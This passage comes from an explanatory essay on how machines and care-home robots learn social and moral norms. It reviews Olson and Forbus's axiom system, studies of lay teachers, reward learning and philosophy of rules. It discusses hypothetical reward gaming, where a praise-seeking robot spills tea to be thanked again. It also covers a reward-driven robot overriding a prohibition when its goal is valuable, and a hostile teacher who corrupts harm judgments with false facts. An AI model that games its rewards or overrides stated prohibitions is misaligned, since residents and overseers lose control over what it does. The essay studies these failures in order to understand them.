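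The axioms also miss some unfair rules even when the system has the relevant facts. Besides the Inverted World, Olson tested the system on the original norms, including "If you are a male, you should not work as a nurse" and a similar rule against women working as mechanical engineers. The system agreed with all 109 original verdicts, which Olson counts as a perfect score. So a system with axioms against unfairness and against hindering people's freedom still learned that men should not be nurses, because it checks acts against the axioms but doesn't check the rules it is taught. A man who works as a nurse harms nobody, so no axiom overrides the taught prohibition. The system would accept "Frank should not sit with us" for the same reason.

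### Changing what counts as harm

Olson and Forbus fix the moral axioms but want a machine to learn from experience what harms people, so that its moral judgments change when the facts do. Olson's example is drunk driving, which is wrong because cars injure people and would not be wrong in the same way in a video game.

A hostile teacher could also get around the axiom against harm by teaching false facts. In the dog example, everything except the axiom is a factual claim. If a teacher convinced the system that dogs are not agents, or that kicking does not hurt them, the axiom would remain but would no longer cover kicking dogs. The system would then treat kicking dogs as a matter of convention, which the teacher could settle by saying that it is fine. This follows from the design, but the Inverted World did not test it, because the false lessons there changed only the verdicts.

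The dissertation's partial answer is that a machine with sensors can check its factual beliefs against what it perceives. A robot could notice that a kicked dog yelps, but it could not see whether a dog counts as an agent or whether a particular way of sharing something is unfair.

People who agree that harm is wrong still disagree about what is harmful. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray argue that harm is something people perceive intuitively and in degrees, rather than an objective matter of reason. In *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2025) trace disagreements between American liberals and conservatives to different assumptions about who is vulnerable.

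Olson and Forbus reply that they want to say what is right, not describe what people think is right. "Some acts are wrong, full stop," they write, and some societies' moral beliefs are therefore wrong. They mention a Brahmin belief that eating chicken after a funeral is immoral because it harms a soul in the afterlife. Their machine should reject this as a moral claim, although it could follow the practice as a convention. But the machine has no direct access to objective harm, only a knowledge base written by people who may be wrong about harm too.

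### Whether people separate morality from convention

Psychologists have also questioned whether people divide norms the way Turiel described. Before 2007, critics mostly pointed to harmless acts that some people treat as moral violations. In one study, children in traditional Arab villages in Israel judged calling a teacher by their first name much as Turiel's theory says people judge moral violations.

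Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, challenged the other half of the theory, which says that permission from an authority does not make harm acceptable. They observed that researchers had nearly always asked about playground offences such as pulling hair, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They asked 1,635 adults online about a wider range of harmful acts. Each person saw two versions of one scenario, and in six of the nine pairs the versions differed in whether an authority had prohibited the act. The table shows the percentage who said the act was OK.

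| Act | Not prohibited | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing soldiers in interrogation training | 58 | 9 |
| Hitting | 52 | 14 |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44 | 5 |
| Whipping | 22 | 6 |
| Abusing prisoners | 15 | 1 |
| Pulling hair | 14 | 4 |

Time mattered as well. Far more people accepted an officer whipping a drunken sailor 300 years ago than in 2004.

These results show that many people's judgments of harm depend on what an authority says, but in four of the six cases most people still condemned the act when nobody had prohibited it. The prohibited versions also add disobedience to the harm. A sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is disobeying his superiors, so some participants may have thought the training was justified and objected only to the disobedience. The participants were volunteers who found the survey through links. About 90 people saw each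 pair of versions in each order, and the order affected the answers in most scenarios. Paulo Sousa and two co-authors later criticised the study, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*.

None of this refutes Olson and Forbus, because their claim is about which norms a machine should hold, whatever people think. But it weakens the support they draw from psychology, which inspired their axioms and supplied their test. It also suggests that lay teachers would often disagree with such a machine. Many of the adults surveyed thought a teacher could spank a pupil where the rules allowed it. Olson and Forbus's system would condemn the spanking if it counted as harm, regardless of the school's rules.

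An axiom without exceptions also causes trouble when harm is justified. A surgeon has to cut patients to cure them. If curing is obligatory, cutting inherits the obligation, and so does causing harm, which contradicts the axiom. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they reveal moral dilemmas, which the system might resolve by comparing degrees of harm. In his dissertation, Olson lists the judgment that the surgeon acts wrongly among the problems he has not solved. He suggests that the axioms might supply reasons for and against an act, with a person making the final judgment. A nurse could then tell the care-home robot that an injection is fine, but the system would need a way to decide who can overrule the axioms.

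### Who chooses the axioms

Olson himself raises the strongest objection, which is that the axioms also come from people. The system therefore still relies on testimony, but gives more weight to its programmers than to its other teachers. He compares this to the theory that an act is right because God commands it, with the programmers in the role of God.

Olson first replies that the axioms are few and very abstract, so they depend less on the outlook of a particular society. In the dissertation he adds that the people who write them should reason behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, as if they did not know their own place in society. He still lists bias in the axioms as another open problem.

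Nearly everyone can accept "do not harm" because it is so abstract, leaving the facts in the knowledge base to determine what it forbids. Olson and Forbus propose more specific duties to remedy the failures on helping, but these would be harder to defend as principles that everyone would accept. "Donate once a year," for example, looks more like one society's custom.

The choice of axioms is also open to dispute. Moral Foundations Theory, which Olson mentions in 2022 as a possible source, includes loyalty, authority and sanctity along with care and fairness. According to SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, the theory's supporters explain disagreements about sex and religion by separate moral mechanisms, including one for purity, while supporters of dyadic morality think that people on both sides are judging harm. Kelly and colleagues cite a study in which Orthodox Jewish children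 in the United States judged that certain religious rules would hold regardless of what an authority said. Olson and Forbus's system has no axiom for sanctity, so it would treat such rules as conventions unless it could connect them to harm or another axiom, and it could drop them if enough people taught it otherwise. Whoever writes the axioms therefore decides whose moral norms other teachers cannot change.

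Developers of commercial language models make similar decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published principles for their models that include some limits users cannot lift, while leaving users free to give instructions about most other things. The main difference is that the override in Olson and Forbus's system is a step in the program, which no testimony about what is right can bypass, whereas a language model has to learn from training to respect its limits. Olson notes that people have managed to get around such safeguards. However, a language model may recognise harm in a situation that nobody has encoded, where Olson and Forbus's system would find no connection to an axiom and accept what its teacher said. In either case, a resident who thinks a fixed rule is wrong cannot change it by teaching the robot, and would have to persuade the developer.

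## How well ordinary people teach

Whatever principles a developer fixes in advance, a care-home robot would still have to learn from residents and staff which chair is Frank's and when the television goes off. The tests of instruction described so far give little evidence of how well residents and staff would teach it, because researchers wrote or tidied the sentences. In other experiments, members of the public did the teaching, some of them teaching norms and others ordinary tasks.

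### Naming norms on request

For *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (2020), Malle, Rosen and colleagues recruited 80 people online and showed each of them pictures of four everyday places, such as a library, a beach or a restaurant. Participants had up to a minute per picture to type whatever came to mind. Some listed what one is "supposed to do here" and others what one is "not allowed to do here".

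People named between 3.7 and 7.4 norms on average, depending on the place, and about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per place. On average, 77% named the most common prescription for a place, but agreement dropped quickly, and fewer than a quarter named the tenth most common. A resident asked to list norms without prompts would therefore leave out many that she shares with her neighbours.

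People recognise norms much better than they recall them. In a second study, 100 participants saw a place and 14 actions, and judged whether each action was a norm there. Seven of the actions were common answers for that place from the first study, and seven were common answers for other places. Nearly everyone recognised the prescriptions that belonged to the place, although most of these had occurred to only a minority of participants in the first study.

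The teachers were less good at rejecting norms that did not belong. They accepted about half of the prescriptions from other places, and between 70% and 82% of the prohibitions, whichever place these came from. Some of this is reasonable, since much of what is forbidden in a library is also forbidden in a boardroom. But a teacher who agrees to most of the prohibitions a robot suggests will leave it with rules it doesn't need.

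Malle and colleagues propose a "Norm Learning Game" in which the system suggests a series of actions for a given setting and the user comments on them. This would help because people remember norms better when they are shown them. The results on prohibitions suggest that the system should also ask where else a rule applies, instead of assuming that a "yes" in one room holds everywhere.

### Instructing and evaluating

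No machine learned anything in those two studies, whereas *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) reports on people teaching a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could instruct the robot or evaluate the actions it proposed, and 89.5% did both. They adapted their method to the difficulty of the task, what the robot had just done and how much it seemed to have learned. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that people also respond to their emerging trust in the robot.

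*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) likewise found that people use both commands and ratings to teach norms to a simulated robot, and that they choose between them according to how expert the robot seems and how it is progressing. This is encouraging, because one lucky success could easily mislead a teacher who judged the robot only by its latest action. It also counts against systems that accept only ratings or only commands, since most teachers choose to use both. However, the robot in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* offered only two methods, so the experiment cannot show whether people would also have given reasons or acted out the right behaviour if they could.

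A spoken comment, such as "Lovely, but not so close to Frank," can also carry both of the signals that Alkoby and colleagues wanted on separate channels. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues let teachers say whatever they liked, first to human learners and then to three artificial ones. Their method splits each comment into approval or disapproval of particular features of the situation, rather than giving it one overall score.

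### How a robot can learn from both

*Norm Learning with Reward Models* also describes an algorithm that learns from instructions and evaluations together. It treats the norms of a setting as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the robot can be in. Situations that break a norm should get a low number. The robot is not given the right numbers, so it starts with a guess, works out how it would act if the guess were right, and adjusts the guess until its behaviour fits what the teacher has said.

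Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, explain a version of this in detail. Their robot moves around a grid of 50 cells and has to reach a goal without entering prohibited rooms, which it can recognise by colour. Each colour has a weight, and the list of weights $w$ is the robot's current guess about the norms. From these weights, the robot computes the long-run value $Q_w(s,a)$ of making move $a$ from cell $s$. It then chooses its moves with probability

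$$\pi(a \mid s; w) = \frac{e^{Q_w(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_w(s,a')}}$$

so that better moves are more likely but no move is ruled out. When the teacher names the right move $a_f$, the robot changes its weights to make that move more likely, which amounts to reducing $-\log \pi(a_f \mid s; w)$. When the teacher instead gives the robot's own move $a$ a score $f$, the robot reduces $-f \log \pi(a \mid s; w)$. A positive score makes the move more likely in future and a negative score makes it less likely. Comparing the two expressions shows why one method can handle both kinds of teaching. An instruction has the same effect as a score of 1 for a move that the robot has not made.

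Because the weights belong to colours and not to single cells, one correction changes how the robot behaves in every room of that colour. If bedrooms share a colour and a resident sends the robot out of hers, it becomes less likely to enter any of them. That saves a lot of teaching if she meant all bedrooms. If she meant only her own, the robot has learned an over-general rule, and it cannot learn the right one without a way to tell her room from the others.

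A reward function also turns a norm into a penalty that other factors can outweigh. If the goal is valuable enough, or the permitted route long enough, the robot may cut through a prohibited room, even though a teacher who says "never go in there" presumably means that it should stay out regardless.

### Praise that the robot misreads

Hsiung and colleagues tested their robot with simulated teachers, and its success depended on what the teachers' scores meant. One teacher judged each move by the long-term consequences of the robot's current behaviour. With this teacher, robots that looked far ahead reached the goal but broke many norms. Those that looked only a short way ahead hardly ever reached it, though they broke few norms. Another teacher judged only the latest move, as if the robot would behave perfectly from then on, and penalised violations immediately. Robots that looked far ahead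 learned well from this teacher.

The difference arises because the robot treats each score as a judgment of the move it has just made, which is what the second teacher intends. The first teacher's scores depend partly on what the robot usually does. If the robot stops halfway into Frank's room, when yesterday it went right up to his bed, a resident might say "Much better!" She means that it has improved, but this robot would learn that halfway in is a good place to be.

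Earlier research cited by Hsiung and colleagues showed that people can give scores that depend on the learner's current behaviour, which could be a serious problem with real teachers. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared two accounts of why people reward a learner: to shape its behaviour directly, as one might train an animal, or to communicate with it. They concluded in favour of communication. A robot that only tries to collect praise could go badly wrong with a teacher who uses rewards to communicate. If a resident thanks it for mopping up spilled tea, it has a reason to spill more and be thanked again, which it would not have if it understood the thanks as a message.

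Mixing the two kinds of teaching worked well in the simulations, where more instruction reduced violations and more evaluation helped the robot reach its goal. Hsiung and colleagues judged 70% instruction and 30% evaluation the best compromise, although the exact proportions made only a modest difference. The simulated teachers switched between the methods at random. People switch for a reason, so they may teach this robot better, as Hsiung and colleagues hope, but the scores they give will be less consistent than a program's.

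In *Norm Learning with Reward Models*, the robot also learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable to go through, instead of commenting on how it moved within a room. This suits lay teachers, since a resident would more naturally talk about rooms than about steps to the left or right. But this comparison, too, used simulated teachers. This is common in the field. Metz (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, also simulated all six kinds of feedback in a broader comparison. These experiments show what an algorithm can do with well-behaved feedback, and the experiments with human teachers show that people want to give more than one kind. Neither set of experiments establishes how well a robot with this algorithm would learn from an untrained person.

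### What teachers believe the robot has learned

Teachers decide what to say next partly based on what they think the learner already knows. They can be wrong about this even when the lesson seems to be going well.

Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people to teach or only supervise a virtual healthcare robot that was meant to be learning the norms of its setting. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none, and participants reported their trust in it throughout. Compared with those who only supervised, people who taught the robot lost less trust at the start, gained more trust in how it would perform on additional tasks, and attributed more of its improvement to themselves. These results held even when the robot learned slowly.

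The researchers controlled the robot's improvement, so the teachers were taking credit for progress they had not caused. Their patience would be useful with a real robot, since people who give up after the first few mistakes will not teach it much. The extra trust is more worrying, because a nurse who has spent a morning correcting a robot's manners may let it do other jobs unsupervised, without any evidence that it behaves better in those.

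Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, found similar illusions when they reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. They compared when each robot updated what it had learned with when its teacher could have noticed an update. In some experiments the robot did not learn at all, but it followed the teacher with its gaze or responded in other scripted ways. This was enough to make people exaggerate their movements and adjust their timing, even though nothing they did would change the robot's later behaviour.

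Other robots did learn, but only after the session ended. Their teachers could not see what was still missing and tended to give redundant demonstrations. Dallas and colleagues trace much of the trouble to people's experience of teaching other people. We expect a pupil to change a little during the lesson, and use those changes to decide whether to repeat something, correct it or move on.

Several of the reviewed studies tested ways to give teachers better information. In one, people gave demonstrations and the robot then asked which of several behaviours they preferred. It learned better, and its users were more satisfied, than when it had only demonstrations. In another, a robot that asked for particular demonstrations as it learned reduced its teachers' mental workload and learned faster than one that received all its demonstrations first. Even a robot that only changed its position between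 trials got more varied demonstrations, because people came to see variety as important.

Dallas and colleagues conclude that the timing of help matters more than its amount. They chose the studies from a single reference list, so their general claims sometimes rest on two or three experiments. The studies also concern robot teaching in general, with tasks such as stacking objects. Help is probably harder to time when teaching norms, because a teacher can see whether a stack has fallen over but not whether an idle robot has understood a prohibition.

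Having the robot repeat the lesson would help here. If it says "I'll stay out of all the bedrooms unless somebody calls me", the resident can correct the rule before the robot acts on it. In a controlled study for a doctoral thesis, Tarakli (2026) found that people who were more deeply involved in teaching a robot felt more invested in it, but whether they viewed it positively depended strongly on its transparency and behavior. However, Dallas and colleagues point out that making a robot's learning visible often makes more work for the teacher, who has to answer its questions or label examples. When the learning is not visible, teaching takes less effort but people know less about what the robot has learned.

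### Working out what the teacher left out

When people state a norm, they usually leave part of it unsaid. If a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and somebody says "Don't, that's Casey's!", the speaker has conveyed three things, according to *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019). The mug belongs to Casey, the robot must not pick it up, and the reason is that it is Casey's. The prohibition covers only the mug, but the reason is a norm that also applies to Casey's other belongings.

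Tan and colleagues built a robot that can use all three. It stores each norm as a condition that makes an action forbidden. For example, it must not throw an object away if somebody owns it. It separately records which actions people have allowed or forbidden on particular objects. If somebody states a norm, the robot can learn it in one step. Otherwise, it looks for a rule that covers the forbidden objects but not the allowed ones, and revises the rule as new examples come in.

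The robot treats a stated norm as possibly too broad but not too narrow. "Don't touch my stuff!" might mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", because speakers leave out what the context makes clear. It almost never means "Don't touch anybody's stuff", because a speaker who meant that would have said so. Tan and colleagues take both assumptions from Grice, whose work Olson and Forbus also used to interpret permissions. So the robot checks a new rule against the permissions it already has and adds conditions to the rule where they conflict. For example, if Frank has already let it take his things from the dining table, it could apply his later "Don't touch my things" only to the rest of the building.

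A correction can also teach the robot who owns what. Suppose the robot knows that it must not throw away anybody's belongings. It finds a scarf and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is Frank's and, independently, a 20% chance that it is Maria's. The chance that at least one of them owns it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If a nurse now says "Don't throw that away", and no other rule could explain this, Bayes' rule gives

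$$P(\text{Frank's} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{1 \times 0.3}{0.44} \approx 0.68$$

The nurse has mentioned neither Frank nor ownership, but the robot now has a better idea of whose scarf it is.

This only works if the robot's rule is correct. A surprising correction might mean that the robot was wrong about the scarf or about the rule, and the nurse is unlikely to say which. Tan and colleagues used a rough threshold to decide. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the robot's rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps the rules and changes its beliefs about ownership.

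Tan and colleagues tested the system on a simulated table with 20 coloured blocks and three owners, whose hidden rules included "do not pick up anything that belongs to agent 2". When the system was told who owned what and given the correct permissions for every block, its rules were 99.5% accurate. With permissions for half of the blocks, accuracy was 94.5%, and with a quarter it was 78.7%. Assuming that everything was allowed would have given 58.3%. With few examples, the learned rules often meant something quite different from the real ones, even though they predicted most of the verdicts correctly. Someone who checked the robot on a handful of objects could easily miss the difference. To correct such errors, Tan and colleagues let people state the actual rule when they notice a problem.

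In another test, the system had to throw away every block it was allowed to. It made about 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that assumes everything is allowed. But after each mistake it received the true permissions, and the true owners where ownership mattered, which is more than most people would think to provide. No lay teacher took part. In a video of the system running on a real robot, the two people who correct it are called Xuan and Jake, the names of two of the authors.

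### When to ask

A robot that narrows or extends people's rules on its own will sometimes guess wrong. It could ask instead, but as Scheutz warned, people tire of a robot that keeps asking. In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tried to make a language model ask only when necessary. Their agent, which runs on GPT-4, helps a person collect gems from behind locked doors. Before responding, it decides whether an instruction is clear and, if not, what is wrong with it.

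If an instruction is incomplete, the agent fills the gap from the situation. Someone who asks "Can you pass me the red keys?" hasn't said how many, but if two red doors block the way to the gem, the person needs two. The agent asks for clarification if an instruction has several possible meanings, refers to something that doesn't exist or has nothing to do with the task. It also suggests possible answers, so if someone asks for a green key when there is none, it asks whether they want the yellow key, the red one or both.

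On 55 instructions, the GPT-4 agent's task accuracy was 95.3% with this procedure and 74.7% without it. It recognised every unclear instruction but wrongly treated three of the 20 clear ones as incomplete. It is uncertain how much of the gain came from Grice's principles, because the better version also had to write out what was wrong with each instruction before answering, and that extra reasoning may have helped by itself. The first author scored the answers, and no lay teachers took part. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might need less of this guidance.

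An agent learning norms should decide differently when to guess and when to ask. "We take turns with the television" is incomplete in Saad and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't say how long a turn lasts. If an agent guesses the wrong number of keys, somebody has to make a second trip, but a care-home robot that guesses the wrong length of turn may take the remote control from a resident in the middle of her programme. The robot should therefore consider how much a wrong guess would upset people, as well as what kind of information the teacher left out.

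In *GRACE* (2024), a language model predicts how socially appropriate a robot's possible actions are in a given scene. Where the prediction is uncertain, the system combines it with people's explanations of their own judgments. Explanations help because the same average rating can hide different opinions. Suppose half the residents want the robot to vacuum in the morning because they nap after lunch, and the other half want it to vacuum after lunch because they sleep late. Both times would get middling average ratings, which give the robot very little basis for choosing. The residents' explanations would suggest vacuuming just before lunch.

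Predictions that used the explanations beat several alternatives. The system could also produce sensible explanations for the scores people gave, which a teacher could check. But *GRACE* acknowledges that the system may misjudge which scenes are uncertain, and so ask for explanations it doesn't need or rely on the language model when it should have asked. The second error is more likely to affect a resident whose home is unlike most others, such as one where people talk through films.

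## Which norms can be put into words

If the residents of a care home talk during films, they may never think to tell the robot, but any of them could do so in one sentence, and the robot might learn it by asking the right question. The residents can also tell when teasing another resident about his cardigan has gone on too long, but few of them could explain how they know. If none of them can explain it, asking won't help the robot much.

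People may leave a norm out of a lesson because they cannot state it or because they do not think to. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how far a sentence can guide conduct, and their arguments help to distinguish the two cases.

### What a general rule settles in advance

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, compares two fathers taking their sons to church. One says that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat and tells the boy to do as he does. The boy who watches has to work out which details matter, such as whether he must use the same hand, move as slowly, or put the hat under the seat. AI agents that copied other agents' personal habits along with the group's norm had the same difficulty. The boy who hears the rule knows which part matters and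 can apply it by himself in any church.

But a norm stated in words can still leave some cases unclear. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but people could argue either way about bicycles, roller skates and electric toy cars. Hart calls this uncertainty the open texture of rules. Clarifying the ban reduces it but doesn't remove it, because each clarification uses general words that have borderline cases of their own.

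Hart thinks even a perfectly precise language would not solve the problem. We are "men, not gods", so we cannot foresee every combination of facts, and we have not decided what we want in the cases we did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but she had not thought of toy cars, so she never chose between a quiet park and letting children play with them. When a child turns up with one, somebody has to make that choice, which makes the rule more definite.

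This affects what a robot can learn by asking. Suppose a care home bans pets from the dining room, and a resident comes to lunch with a robotic cat. The robot can ask the manager whether the rule covers the cat, but she has to decide, and she may want to hear from the other residents first. If the robot took her first reply as a report of what the rule had always meant, it would be wrong, because she would have just made a hasty decision.

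Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that even the clear cases were less clear than Hart supposed. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's counterexample, in which some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose.

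If he is right, a machine that stores rules without their reasons, as Olson and Forbus's does, never fully learns a rule. Hart's view is more favorable to rules without reasons, and daily life mostly supports it, since cases like the truck on a pedestal are rare. But a teacher can satisfy both philosophers by adding the reason. Given the rule "No pets in the dining room, because they beg for food", a listener who can reason from the explanation can work out whether it applies to the robotic cat.

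She can also add rulings as cases come up. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Hart and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein agree that a rule gets its meaning from how people interpret it in one context after another, although Sunstein thinks the past cases matter more than the general rule. A robot could keep a list of such cases beside each rule.

### Why more words do not finish the job

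A teacher who tries to close the remaining gaps by explaining herself in more detail faces a difficulty that Ludwig Wittgenstein raised in his *Philosophical Investigations*. His paradox, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, is that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action can fit the rule under some interpretation.

Saul Kripke turned the paradox into an example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Suppose that somebody has only ever added numbers below 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant a different operation, "quaddition":

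$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In Kripke's example, every sum a man has done so far fits both addition and another operation that gives 5 for 68 and 57. He now works out 68 + 57 as 125, and a sceptic asks what shows that the answer should not be 5. The man can reply that he learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can give that instruction an odd meaning too. Kripke agreed that nobody sane would sincerely propose the sceptic's interpretation, but he wanted to know which fact made it false.

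"We take turns with the television" has the same weakness. Every evening so far fits this rule, but also fits one in which the residents take turns until Christmas and Frank chooses from then on. Nobody would mean the second rule, but the words alone do not exclude it, and any clarification would also need interpreting.

In a passage quoted by the philosopher Roderick Long, Wittgenstein answers that people can still grasp a rule in a way "which is not an interpretation" and which shows in how they follow it. *The Paradox in PU § 201* likewise reads him as attacking the idea that understanding always needs interpretation. Commentators disagree about whether something else gives a rule its meaning. *Metis AI* (2026), which applies the argument to AI systems, holds that a community's continuing practice fixes what a rule means in a new case. Long thinks it is a mistake to look for anything that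 gives a rule its meaning, including a community's practice.

It follows that stating a norm teaches it only to a listener who would apply it to new cases roughly as the speaker would. People who grew up with the same practices mostly do. A program that has only the facts its developers encoded may apply the norm quite differently. A language model learned from text written by people who were following such norms, so it usually applies them as those people would, though nothing guarantees this.

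### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". A common example, used in *tacit knowledge* (2020) and elsewhere, is recognising a face. Most people could find a friend in a crowd but could not describe their friend's face well enough for a stranger to find them.

Polanyi admitted that it is hard to say exactly what his observation means, and how many norms people can tell depends on what counts as telling. For Hart's reasons, people can state hardly any norm as a rule that a stranger could apply to every case, but they can convey nearly every norm if it is enough to say whether each case is all right. The resident who cannot explain when teasing goes too far can still say "That's enough now," and a robot can learn from such verdicts.

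Many norms that look tacit can be put into words but rarely are. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, give the example of using a stranger's toothbrush, which people rarely forbid explicitly, although anybody could. One way to identify such a norm is to state it and see whether people agree at once. In Malle's studies, nearly everyone recognised prescriptions that only a minority had thought to list, so lay teachers could probably put into words a good share of the norms they leave out.

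### From plain bans to conflicts between norms

The table lists eight kinds of norm, ordered roughly by how much of each one a sentence can convey. The order is based on judgment rather than measurement.

| Kind of norm | Example | What the sentence conveys | What it leaves out | What else could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prohibition | "Don't go into Frank's room." | The act to avoid | Borderline cases, emergencies | The reason for the ban |
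| Permission | "You may open the curtains." | That the act is allowed | How long for, and whether anyone minds | The ban it relaxes, people's reactions |
| Norm of a place or role | "Staff eat after the residents." | Who should do what | Who counts as staff, where the rule stops | Rotas, floor plans, the scene itself |
| Norm with open-ended exceptions | "Don't wake anyone before eight unless it's important." | The default | What is important enough | The reason, past rulings |
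| Graded norm | "Don't talk so loudly." | The direction of the change | The amount | Demonstration, correction |
| Duty that needs judgment | "Keep an eye on Maria." | The aim | What to do, when and how much | Examples, somebody to ask |
| Norm everyone assumes | (Nobody says it.) | Nothing | The whole norm | Background knowledge, suggestions to agree to |
| Weight of competing norms | "Always knock." "Bring the pills on time." | Each norm separately | Which one gives way | Words for strength, what people give up |

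Bans work best when hardly anything could outweigh them. Hart's example is killing. Legislators can forbid it outright, instead of asking for "due respect for human life", because few circumstances would change their minds and they can name most of them, such as self-defence. An arbitrary convention can become just as hard to outweigh. It doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, but once a rule exists, almost nothing justifies driving on the other side. Most house rules are easier to outweigh. The robot should go into Frank's room if he falls, but whoever told it to keep out probably didn't mention falls.

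A listener learns less from a permission than from a ban. A resident who lets the robot open the curtains may prefer them shut but be too polite to say so. To follow a norm tied to a place or role, the listener has to recognise that place or role. "Staff eat after the residents" is usually clear, but it doesn't specify whether a volunteer who stays for lunch counts as staff.

Hart argues that we can have rules even though nobody can list every exception in advance: "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." He imagines promising to visit a friend and then finding that the visit would mean neglecting somebody who is dangerously ill. Everyone accepts this excuse, but promises in general are still binding. Someone learning a rule therefore needs a sense of which excuses people would accept, and that comes from knowing those people's other priorities.

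Of the norms in the table, those about distance, tone and timing come closest to being impossible to state as general rules, although people have little trouble judging a particular case. The teacher could give a figure for distance, such as one metre, but the right distance depends on the noise in the room, how well Maria hears and whether she is upset. Saying "closer" and then "there" as the robot moves is easier and more exact.

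Language models also apply words for manner inconsistently. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared how language models judge violations of a rule when it is shown alone and in a full list of rules. The verdicts differed significantly for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, depending on the model, and the models were more lenient with the full list. Many of the large shifts concerned rules of style, such as "Be warm".

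Hart's example of a duty that needs judgment is the legal standard of reasonable care. A teacher can illustrate it with "stop, look and listen" at a road, but looking is useless if it would not avert the danger, and stopping may be wrong for a driver taking a bleeding man to hospital. Reasonable care means taking precautions that prevent serious harm without sacrificing too much else, and nobody can strike that balance before knowing the case. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), lawmakers use words such as "reasonable" to leave the balancing to judges, and such clauses are especially hard for language models because nobody can break them down into well-defined factors.

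"Keep an eye on Maria" gives a robot the same sort of discretion. Helping is so open-ended that Olson and Forbus's moral axioms could not capture it, and a lay teacher would have trouble capturing it in a sentence too. *Metis AI* adds that people permanently disagree about the meaning of some of the words involved, such as "fairness". Even an attentive robot would find no settled usage of those words to learn.

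A norm that everyone assumes might be the easiest to state, and it ranks low in the table only because people never state it. Competing norms are hard to teach partly because there are so many pairs. A teacher can say that giving pills takes priority over knocking, but 20 norms form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The priority within a pair can also depend on degree, such as whether the delay is five minutes or two hours. Graded phrases such as "frowned upon" help because placing 20 norms on one scale settles some of the 190 comparisons.

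### How much language models supply for themselves

A symbolic learner has to get everything in the table's last two columns from its teachers, its developers or its own observations. A language model already has some of it. Abrams and colleagues tested this with SNIC, a set of scenes involving unstated household norms. In one of their examples, someone in a shared kitchen asks for "a mug", with three within reach, one clean and two with leftover coffee. She presumably wants the clean one, because people drink from clean mugs. If she were clearing up after an event, she might mean the dirty ones.

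The researchers wrote 120 scenes of this kind and asked 210 people online which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object their norm picked out got the most votes or tied for the most. They then used templates to vary the objects and settings, producing 9,000 scenes split equally among seven norms and two conflicts between norms.

Twelve models, all from 2024 or 2025, chose the expected object about 45% of the time on average when they had only the description. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 57.0%, and reached 59.6% when the prompt also described the scene in formal logic. Adding a list of the norms to that prompt raised GPT-4.1's score to 99.6% and the average for the twelve models to 70.5%. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models have a weak grasp of implicit norms but can follow them once somebody provides them.

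The human answers make that conclusion less certain. Depending on the norm, only 31% to 65% of responses named the expected object and nothing else, although many others included it among several. The lowest figure was for one of the conflicts, in which the researchers expected someone tidying a library to remove dirty items from the floor before dealing with books. A sensible person might start with the books, and a model that does so may have all the common knowledge it needs and lack only this library's priorities. A teacher could state those priorities in one sentence, which would also explain why the list of norms helped so much.

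*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models follow norms, rather than whether they understand them. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro controlled an agent in 550 simulated scenes of eleven types. Each scene had an ordinary goal, such as finding a friend's ball, which the agent could reach with or without breaking a norm, such as staying out of other people's bedrooms. The model saw the scene from the agent's viewpoint and chose from a fixed list of actions. The researchers wrote three versions of the prompt, which gave the goal alone, the goal with a general reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", or the goal with the rule itself.

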